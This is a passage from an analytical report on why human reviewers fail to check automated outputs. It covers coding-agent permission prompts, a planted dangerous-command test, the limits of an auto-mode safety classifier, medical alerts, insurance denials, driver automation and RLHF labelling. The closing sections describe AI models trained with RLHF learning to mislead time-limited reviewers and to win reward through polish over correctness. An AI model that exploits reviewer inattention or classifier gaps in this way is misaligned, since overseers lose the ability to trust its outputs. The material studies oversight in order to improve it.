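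Counting a reviewer's actions seems to be of little use. Typing speed and cursor distance did not distinguish the defects reviewers fixed from those they missed, and Dell'Acqua's groups made nearly the same number of clicks even where they spent different amounts of time. A reviewer may go minutes without typing or moving the cursor while working out what could go wrong.

Reviewers can also speed up without checking less well. Dell'Acqua's recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI worked faster in the second half of the task than in the first but were no less accurate, and the new display for agents' work made people faster at finding errors. Researchers could test whether the time a reviewer spends on correct outputs, compared with that person's usual time for outputs of similar length, predicts whether they catch the next planted defect. Time spent on correct outputs is a cleaner measure of checking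 because it doesn't include time spent on repairs.

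## Approval records and a planted-command test from a coding agent

In all these experiments, researchers set the tasks. People who use coding agents at work decide many times a day whether to let an agent act, and the companies that make the agents can record those decisions.

### What a permission prompt costs

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can edit files and run programs on the user's computer. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, and the user allows or refuses each one. The user can avoid further prompts by writing a rule that approves matching commands in advance. In plan mode, the agent studies the code, describes the changes it intends to make, and normally edits nothing until the user approves the plan.

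Other agents ask for approval at different points. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes one agent that can ask once for a whole session and another, Devin, that asks about its plan and then about the finished code.

Each approval prompt is quick to answer, but the time and effort add up. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one programmer said that prompts defeat the point of a fast tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another found it exhausting to read each request and decide. In a simulation reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people took about eight seconds to decide on each request, although the requests were in plain English.

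If a developer's time is worth $60 an hour, eight seconds of reading costs about 13 cents. With the illustrative $20 stake and 60% detection probability, reading is worthwhile only if more than about 1.1% of requests are harmful. Many commands reveal little about their effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a setup script. The command looks routine, but the script could contain anything. If reading the script takes two minutes, the check costs $2 and is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is above about 17%.

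### Commands and plans

The 97% approval rate mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which also reports that many users avoid prompts altogether. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some shell commands in advance. About 5% allowed every command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts switched off. OpenAI likewise found that "a sizable minority" of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with "python".

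Writing such a rule leads to checking lapses only if someone else, such as an employer, is relying on the prompts as a safeguard.

These rules also make the 97% approval rate harder to interpret, because it covers only the requests that users still see. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate, so refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts within months. Users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the mix of users may have changed.

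Users treat plans very differently, rejecting 39% of them. The checking rule may partly explain this. The stake is higher because a bad plan can waste an afternoon of the user's own time. Plans are also easier to judge, because they describe the work in ordinary language and the user knows what they wanted. A plan may take longer to read than a command, but it covers many later actions.

However, plans may be wrong more often. The option to reject a plan is labelled "No, keep planning", and users choose it to tell the agent what to change, so a rejection can mean that a good plan needs one more detail. The people who use plan mode may also be those who most want to review the work.

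To find out, experts who know what each user asked for could grade a random sample of commands and plans. Users refuse 3% of commands. If 4% deserve refusal, users catch at most three-quarters of the bad ones, but if 20% do, they catch at most 15%. The same calculation for plans would show whether users are better at catching bad plans than bad commands, or whether plans are just bad more often.

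An experiment could put the same harmful step, such as deleting a folder the user needs, in a plan for some people and in a command prompt for others. The consequences would be identical, so higher stakes could not explain a difference in how often people caught the step. Researchers would also need to ask participants beforehand how often they expected plans and commands to be wrong.

### One dangerous command

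Anthropic also ran a test with requests it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. Participants knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the participant approved it. Nothing dangerous ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to the automated classifier it wanted to use in place of human approval.

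Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%. The published counts imply the rest of this table.

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Adding these testers as a second check on the classifier would have caught only six of its 116 misses.

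The results also suggest that most refusals in ordinary use have little to do with danger. If users at work also caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and refused nothing else, about 22% of all requests would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% refusal rate. People probably refuse more often because the agent has misunderstood the task. In a survey of 203 developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 65% said they stepped in when the agent misunderstood or headed in the wrong direction, and 34% when it was about to run a risky command.

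Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the command's position. If it didn't, the testers who had answered 50 or more prompts may have differed from the others or had harder tasks. A better test would draw the position at random before each session and report how many testers finished before reaching it.

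Even a real decline could have more than one cause. Testers may have tired, or they may have learned from 50 harmless prompts that dangerous ones are rare. A break halfway through would help separate these explanations, because rest should relieve fatigue without changing what testers had learned.

The decline explains few of the failures, because testers approved most of the commands from the start. If they had blocked 17% throughout, they would have stopped about 179 commands instead of 143, and still approved about 874.

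A simple explanation, based on the checking rule, is that the testers had almost nothing to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and a file deleted in a test environment would have done them little harm. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may therefore have read and understood the command and approved it anyway.

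Other testers may have read the planted command without recognising the danger. Anthropic's article calls the participants "paid professional testers", but a chart caption reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who tests software for a living may not know much about shell commands. To distinguish these cases from skipped checks, Anthropic could have recorded reading times and asked testers straight afterwards what the command would have done.

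People did far better in Yan's experiment. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. None worked in the software industry, but 7 of their 18 requests went beyond the task, the descriptions were clear, and supervising the agent was their only task for a few minutes. The checking rule predicts more checking under these conditions. The experiments differ in too many ways to identify which condition mattered most, but they show that 13.6% is not a general measure of how well people review agents.

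Anthropic published its results while arguing for its own product, and it has not reported how often testers refused harmless commands. Willison, an independent developer, accepts that constant prompts lead people to click without thinking, but wants more independent confirmation of the company's safety claims. The test is good evidence that people with little at stake approve most of the dangerous commands they see, but much weaker evidence of how often developers would approve them on a system they were responsible for.

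### What users of other tools report

Independent surveys cover more tools, but they rely on self-reports. Of the 107 people who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

People also said they focused their effort where the risk was higher, with 76.6% giving more scrutiny to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% to unexpected requests. The checking rule predicts this when reviewers can recognise risky outputs. But a reviewer who has stopped reading won't notice that the next request is unusual, which may be why a clearly dangerous command can get through.

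Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. Careful code review doesn't make up for approving actions without close review, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code.

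Two of the survey's findings fit the checking rule poorly. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% compared with 43%), and the association remained after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. People working on safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny for six of seven types of action. If knowing about incidents raises the error rate people expect, and safety-critical work raises their stake, both groups should check more. However, people who approve freely may run into more incidents as a result, and the harm from a safety-critical failure may fall mostly on others. Still, the survey doesn't support the idea that warnings alone will restore checking.

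Records from other tools are harder to interpret. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that developers merged 91.5% of Claude Code's proposed code changes into projects, compared with 87.1% for OpenAI's Codex, 80.5% for GitHub Copilot and 61.3% for Devin. But a merge doesn't prove that another person reviewed the change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effects clear. These reports help explain how damage gets past users, but we can't use them to estimate how often that happens, because nobody files a report about damage that a user prevented.

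### Monitoring instead of approving

Some users who stop approving individual actions still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed.

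This is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). Interrupting works well when an agent spends ten minutes on the wrong approach, but it is little use against a single command that deletes a folder before the user can react.

### Replacing the user with a classifier

Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a design in which the agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review, because users can inspect and undo the edits later. The second model judges most other actions from the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might otherwise lead it to approve something harmful. Anthropic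 made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans on August 14, 2026, and later extended this to every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

The classifier blocked planted commands at the same rate however long the session lasted, a clear advantage over a tired user. But its miss rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 11% of the planted commands, and an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. That version also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested an early version on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, many of them file edits that the classifier never reviewed.

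In most of the 17% that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger. For example, it identified that a command would delete something, but wrongly treated an earlier remark by the user as permission. A user who reads the request can better judge whether they gave permission, since they know what they meant. Anthropic says auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

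The company also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer who normally uses auto mode but verifies each action by hand on live systems, weighing the time saved against how catastrophic a mistake would be. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual review works better. The comparison also leaves out sessions that were never flagged, so it can't show which mode has less harm overall.

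A classifier could instead filter out safe requests and leave the rest to the user. The checking rule predicts that people would then check more carefully, because a larger share of the requests they see would be harmful. Yan tested such a system with 44 people. A model approved 8 of the 18 actions and sent the other 10 to the user, including all 7 cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of the overreach, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who saw every request. Participants with the filter may not have realised how much it had raised the chance that each request was harmful.

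## Records and surveys from other occupations

Doctors, insurers and drivers have been checking machine outputs since before coding agents existed. Records of their work show what people do when the consequences are real. But nobody assigned the conditions at random, so other differences between the people or the work may explain the results.

### Clinicians and medication alerts

When a doctor prescribes a drug electronically, the software may warn that it interacts badly with another drug or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can act on the alert or override it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues in which clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of alerts.

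A doctor who dismisses a warning without reading it has lapsed, but the records can't show whether the warning was read. Doctors often have information about a patient that the software lacks, so they can be right to override an alert. One who reads 100 warnings and rightly rejects 90 has the same override rate as one who dismisses 90 unread.

Ancker and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians at health centres in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The software showed them drug alerts and reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The number of messages and the share that were repeats varied between clinicians. Of the five features of review work, these mainly affect the effort of checking and the machine's past accuracy, because a clinician who sees many pointless alerts learns to expect little from the next one. People check less when checking seldom changes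 what they do, which happens as a warning system becomes less accurate or as an AI that produces finished work becomes more accurate.

Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so that rate could hardly fall further. They accepted about a fifth of the reminders. The acceptance rate for reminders was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that were repeats. The numbers of patients and visits per year made no clear difference, but these annual totals can't show whether clinicians tired during a day.

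The 30% figure implies that adding a fourth reminder to a visit would not increase the number accepted. A clinician who accepts 20% of three reminders accepts an average of 0.60 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate falls to 14%, and the average is 0.56. This pattern would fit a clinician who has only one spare minute for reminders, but it would also fit a careful clinician whose patients seldom need more than one of the suggested actions.

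The result for repeats may partly reflect overrides causing repeats. A reminder that a clinician overrides may well appear again at the next visit, while acting on it often removes the reason for it. Clinicians who override more would then see more repeats. Ancker and colleagues also tested whether people get used to an alert, by following six new reminders over time. Only the reminder for flu vaccination showed an early peak and then a fall, and patients who came later in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule out that people get used to alerts, and in an earlier study they cite, responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

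Override rates can fall after a hospital removes irrelevant alerts even if staff read the remaining ones no more carefully. After one children's hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. The rate would have fallen by the same amount, with no change in how carefully the pharmacists read, if the retired alerts had made up half of the total and the pharmacists had overridden all of them.

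The most useful evidence comes from a study by Miller and colleagues, also cited by Ancker and colleagues, in which experts reviewed patients' charts and judged which overrides were inappropriate. The only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of less critical alerts that arrived at the same time. Inappropriate overrides are much closer to a measure of lapses, although a clinician can also read an alert and misjudge it.

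Doctors' comments about alerts fit the idea that they give their attention where it might help. *For which clinical rules do doctors want decision support, and why?*, a survey of Dutch general practitioners, found that they wanted support with rules they thought doctors followed for many patients but not nearly all. They didn't want it for rules doctors seldom followed, perhaps because they disagreed with them, or for rules doctors almost always followed. Timing matters too. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and getting an alert about something else. The clinician might well have read the same alert an hour later, and the hospital decides when it appears.

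### Insurance doctors and automated denials

In many American states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the company rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system called PXDX at the insurer Cigna. For each test or procedure, an algorithm checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of conditions for which Cigna would pay for it. If it wasn't, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denials in batches. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

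At that speed, all 300,000 denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. One doctor signed 121,000 of the denials. Even if this doctor had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, they would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". When asked whether PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, it said the description was "incorrect" but declined to give details. It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Former Cigna doctors told the reporters they had used the system to reject claims quickly. The Hospitalist later reported that two Cigna members had sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to review claims thoroughly, fairly and objectively.

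The system affected at least three of the five features:

- Checking cost: former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records, so a real check would have meant leaving the normal process to find them.
- Reward: each month, the doctors received a scorecard showing how many cases they had cleared.
- Visibility of errors: Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so a doctor who signed a wrong denial would seldom hear about it. In one case, an independent reviewer found a $350 blood test justified seven months after the patient had it.

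But these features didn't vary in a way that allows a comparison. Nobody reported what the same doctors did with more time, or how many denials were wrong. One doctor signed 121,000 denials and another 63,000 in the same two months, but the second may have received fewer cases.

Cigna shared responsibility with the doctors, because its process didn't include the review that many states' laws required. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the process, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors. The records are good evidence that doctors can sign without checking. They provide very little evidence about how doctors choose whether to check, because the company had mostly made that choice for them.

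### Drivers of partly automated cars

Many new cars can steer within a lane and keep their distance from the car in front, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. Drivers have a larger personal stake in errors than any other reviewer discussed so far, but their experience of the car's past accuracy varies.

People may stop paying attention when failures are rare, even if the stakes are very high. Suppose a driver expects to have to intervene suddenly once in 100 hours, and that a failure during a glance away would cause a crash as bad as losing $100,000. A two-second glance then has an expected cost of about 56 cents. If a few trouble-free months persuade the driver that failures come once in 1,000 hours, the expected cost falls to about 6 cents, and reading a message may seem worth the risk.

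In *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019) used in-car cameras to compare two groups of people driving cars with automation. Fifty people drove their own cars for a year. With the automation on, their odds of doing something else that used their eyes or hands were 1.8 times those on similar drives when it was available but off. They also glanced at things unrelated to driving more often and for longer. Another 120 people, who borrowed a car for four weeks, were instead more likely to do other things while driving manually.

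Dunn and colleagues suggest that drivers pass through phases, from testing an unfamiliar system to relying on it too much. This is plausible, but the owners and borrowers were different people in different cars, and the owners had picked theirs. The researchers matched only the owners' drives by driver, speed and time of day.

Following the same people avoids some of these problems. In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent Volvos to three groups for four weeks and measured how often they did things such as eating, grooming or using a phone.

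| Group | Distracted with automation, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Distracted driving manually, weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Hours with automation, weeks 1–2 and 3–4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (10 people) | 5.7% | 18.8% | 12.1% | 16.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 people) | 7.4% | 24.7% | 12.8% | 9.6% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 people) | 31.8% | 33.7% | 15.2% | 18.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

Distraction with the automation on more than tripled in groups A and B. Those figures are based on little driving, as the last column shows. Group B's 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes, and group A's increase was not statistically significant. Group C's drivers were distracted about a third of the time from the start. They used the automation far more than the other groups, so they may have got used to it within the first two weeks. But Volvo had also updated the software between groups, and group C's training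 had emphasised the automation's benefits, while the other groups heard more about its limits.

Drivers' glances changed less. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) followed 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulders rose by 9 percentage points, but the share they spent looking at the car's central display fell by 8 points, so they probably looked at the road almost as much as before. The researchers measured glances only around the car's reminders to hold the wheel, when drivers may have been less attentive than usual, and many videos were too unclear to use.

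Drivers adapted to the car's reminders to keep their hands on the wheel. If a driver ignored the first silent alert, the car began to beep, and eventually it slowed down and switched off automatic steering for the rest of the trip. By the fourth week, first alerts per mile had risen by 26%, while alerts that escalated had fallen by 64%. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again sooner after an alert ended. They had learned how long they could ignore an alert before it escalated. This is strong evidence that people respond to consequences, but drivers learned that they could avoid these consequences by touching the wheel, and in 3% of cases they did so with a knee or another part of the body.

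Other studies found no increase in inattention. Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, saw no change in ten drivers' head movements over 12 weeks of access to automation. But head position did not reliably show where the drivers were looking, so the study could have missed a real change. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety reports an experiment in which partial automation raised drivers' mental workload, perhaps because the drivers paid more attention to the road.

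Comparisons between driving with and without automation are also difficult to interpret because drivers choose when to switch it on. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* reports longer glances off the road with Autopilot on. Some of the difference could arise because people use Autopilot on easy roads, where looking away is safer. Stapel and colleagues found a hint of such selection. Drivers moved their heads more during manual motorway driving once they had automation than in the month before, possibly because they took over when conditions required more attention.

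### What workers say about their own checking

Surveys can cover people whose checking leaves no record. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which 319 knowledge workers reported on 936 real uses of generative AI. The more confidence people had in the AI, the less critical thinking they reported.

The checking rule predicts this, but the survey can't show whether the confidence was misplaced. Someone who asks an AI to reformat a list may be right to trust it and not think hard. Failing to check could also keep confidence high, because people who don't examine an AI's work never find the mistakes that would lower their confidence. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to grade the outputs and change people's confidence, for instance by showing a random half of them the AI's record on similar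 tasks.

Newer surveys include more direct questions about checking, but the results depend on the question. In the two 2026 surveys of coding-agent users, about half of one sample said they read permission requests carefully, while almost two-thirds of the other said they often approved some actions without close review. The same people could give both answers if they read most requests carefully but approve familiar ones without close review.

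Survey answers about driving can differ widely from measured behaviour. In a survey cited by Dunn and colleagues, about 30% of owners said they were comfortable doing other things while the car controlled its speed. In a study of 120 drivers cited by Stapel and colleagues, cameras recorded people doing other things 60% of the time, whether or not the automation was on. The two figures measure different things, and some of those activities may have been harmless, but the first figure would have been a poor estimate of the second.

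People also can't report errors they failed to notice, and the programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident in their code. Self-reports can't provide a lapse rate, because people who believe they checked properly will say so. Self-reports are more useful for finding out why people deliberately skip checks, which outputs they consider safe, and whether they think they check less than they used to. They could also provide the estimates of error rates and effort needed to test the checking rule.

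### Causes outside the reviewer

The field records match the laboratory findings on three points. People pay less attention to outputs that are seldom useful, as clinicians seem to do with repeated reminders. Some drivers, like the participants in simulated cockpits, pay less attention to automation that keeps working, although the evidence is mixed. People also respond to the consequences they actually face, as the Tesla drivers did.

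But participants in an experiment usually have time to check and permission to disagree. An employee may have neither. If a reviewer has *T* hours for *N* outputs and a real check takes *t* hours, the share they can check is at most:

*T*/(*N* × *t*)

If properly reviewing an insurance claim took five minutes, the Cigna doctor who denied 121,000 claims could have checked about 3% of them in 320 hours. A bonus might have changed which claims were in that 3%, but it could not have raised the share much. A quota can also discourage checking indirectly. If reviewers lose pay or standing when they fall behind, each careful check takes effort and also puts their pay or standing at risk.

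The laboratory studies of efficacy suggest that authority matters as much as time. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators have said that a company can't avoid this restriction with a token review, and that the reviewer must have the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

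Employers also influence whether reviewers keep that knowledge. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 19 experienced doctors who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancer. The doctors found such growths in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced AI assistance, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. Critics point out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection. If the loss of skill is real, an employer who removes people from the work makes them less likely to detect errors, and later pays more for each error they find.

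Making reviewers liable for errors raises their personal stake, so the checking rule predicts more checking. Liability works only if reviewers have the time, information and authority to check. Otherwise they can only accept the blame, reject everything doubtful or leave. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require, and that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on front-line staff who had little power over the system, while the agencies and suppliers who chose it escape blame.

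Green's first point may be too pessimistic. Higher pay and clearer explanations reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, so poor oversight is partly due to conditions. But most of the people who could change those conditions are not reviewers. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a legal study, similarly argues that lawmakers should regulate the whole system around the human instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

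Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that its plan for human oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan. The agency would need to measure how many known errors its own staff catch with the caseload, records and power to refuse that they will have on the job. A test with volunteers who had unlimited time would be poor evidence.

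## Lapses by the people whose judgments train AI models

A reviewer who misjudges an answer while a company is training an AI model can harm more people than an insurance doctor who signs a wrong denial without reading it. The denial harms one patient, but the model may learn from the reviewer's mistake and repeat it to every user.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reviewer sees two AI answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers, and then train the AI to produce answers with high scores. They usually fit the scores with the Bradley–Terry model:

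Pr(A chosen over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Here *r*_A and *r*_B are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, reviewers should choose each answer half the time. They should choose the higher-scoring answer 60% of the time if the gap is 0.4, and 88% of the time if it is 2. Developers estimate the gap from reviewers' choices as the log odds, ln(Pr/(1 − Pr)). So when reviewers split evenly, the two answers get the same score, even if one contains a serious flaw that nobody looked for.

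### When carelessness is only noise

Suppose reviewers choose the better answer 80% of the time when they are careful, but toss a coin on a random half of pairs. They then choose the better answer 65% of the time overall, and the gap between the two answers' scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.62. The better answer still scores higher, but developers need about four times as many comparisons to be equally sure that it is better.

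Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this kind of noise by training reward models on a public set of human choices after swapping some of them at random. Swapping 10% of the choices reduced the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reviewers who guessed on a fifth of the pairs without reading them would add about the same amount of noise, since half their guesses would be wrong, and a developer who tracked only accuracy would probably not notice. The average gap between the scores of the two responses in a pair was more sensitive. It fell by half when Wu swapped about 16% of the choices for a small model and 33% for a larger one.

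Simulated carelessness did more damage when it affected close choices. When Wu swapped the 30% of choices with the smallest gaps, the reward model reversed 40% of its preferences, compared with 23% when Wu swapped the clearest choices. This test is harsher than real inattention, because people who don't read a pair still choose correctly about half the time. But reviewers probably give up most often on pairs that are hard to tell apart.

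### How unequal effort can reverse a ranking

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models reviewers whose effort varies from pair to pair. The log odds of choosing answer *i* over answer *j* are:

η + β × (*R*_i − *R*_j)

*R* is the value the reviewer would give an answer after thinking it through. The attention multiplier β sets how strongly the difference in value between the two answers affects the choice, and it can vary from pair to pair. If β is zero, the choice contains no information about quality. The default η is a bias towards one answer for reasons other than its value, such as its position on the screen or its confident tone.

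If there is no default and β is the same for every pair, the log odds equal β*R*_i − β*R*_j. This is the Bradley–Terry model with every score multiplied by β. Halving everyone's attention therefore halves all the scores and leaves their order unchanged, but it quadruples the number of comparisons needed to find that order, because that number grows with 1/β².

Unequal attention is more dangerous. For example, suppose three summaries of a long report, A, B and C, have true values of 2, 1 and 0. B and C have the same layout, so it is easy to see that C leaves out a section. A has a different layout, so comparing it with B or C requires going back to the report, which few reviewers do. The numbers below follow an example from Xing.

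| Pair | True gap | Attention (β) | Log odds | Choose the better summary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

The majority is right about every pair. But no set of scores can reproduce these results, because the gap between A and C would have to equal the sum of the other two gaps, which is 2.4, and it is only 0.4. The Bradley–Terry fit is therefore a compromise. When reviewers compare every pair equally often, the fit matches each answer's total number of wins. With 100 comparisons per pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120, B wins 40 + 88 = 128, and C wins 40 + 12 = 52. The fitted scores are 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C.

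The reward model therefore ranks B above A, although 60% of reviewers preferred A when they saw the two together. B ranks higher because reviewers could so easily see that it was better than C. A million comparisons in the same proportions would give the same wrong ranking. If reviewers compared A with B one and a half times as often as the other pairs, A would rank first, so the result depends partly on how often the developer shows each pair.

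Xing also proves that choices alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults. An even split between two answers can mean that they are about equally good, or that one has a large flaw few people noticed. Silent defects are likely to produce the second case, and collecting more choices of the same kind won't reveal them.

The evidence that this happens in practice is limited. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different AI models. Of the variation in the votes, 4.2% was of a kind that no set of scores can reproduce, compared with 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The mismatch is small, and Xing acknowledges that pooling votes by different people on different questions could also produce it. The three-summary example shows that unequal attention can reverse a ranking, but not how often this happens in a real reward model.

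Response times could help developers tell close calls from missed flaws. Xing also analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. The time taken was a better guide to the size of the difference than a single choice, which revealed almost nothing about it. In RLHF, when reviewers split evenly between two outputs, slow responses might therefore mean that the choice was close, and fast ones that nobody checked for flaws. Developers would have to test this, because the bar task involved little reading that people could skip.

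Other studies suggest that reviewers' choices are often unreliable. In an experiment by Wu, 50 people chose between AI answers and then explained their choices. For some pairs, the screen showed the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps. Their explanations are therefore poor evidence of care, although the missed swaps don't show that they chose carelessly, since people can forget a careful choice between two unfamiliar texts.

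*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the most inconsistent reviewers reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the inconsistency were random, removing those reviewers should mostly make the majorities clearer, though having fewer reviewers would also flip some close votes. Low effort or the lack of a real opinion could explain the inconsistency. These need different remedies, because a bonus may get people to read more closely but can't give them a settled view on a question they have never considered.

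### Learning to look right at a glance

Even when attention is equal, reviewers' choices can mislead if reviewers have a default. Take a plain, correct answer with a value of 2 and a polished, wrong one with a value of 0, and suppose that polish adds 1 to an answer's score whether or not anyone reads it. With β at 1, the correct answer scores 2 and the polished one 1. If β falls to 0.25, the correct answer's score drops to 0.5, while the polished one's stays at 1. The Bradley–Terry model fits these choices perfectly, so the developer can't detect the problem from the fit. Training then pushes the AI towards polish, because polish earns more reward than correctness.

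Wu's reward models changed in a similar way even when the noise was random. As the choices became less informative, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39.

Training on approval also changes which errors remain. Suppose an AI makes obvious errors in 10% of its outputs and silent ones in another 5%. A glance catches all the obvious errors and none of the silent ones, so its detection probability is 67%. If training removes everything reviewers reject, the error rate falls to 5%, but the detection probability of a glance falls to zero, and the AI looks perfect to a reviewer who only glances. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* makes this argument about AI-written safety research, where the remaining errors would be those reviewers are least likely to catch. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (Cao, 2025) uses information theory to reach a related conclusion.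 If each judgment carries only limited information about what people want, more labels alone can't remove the resulting error, and further training tends to fit quirks of the feedback.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of how people judge AI outputs under time limits. They trained one model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They gave 35 people three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised the reviewers' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right.

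| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, with a reward model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

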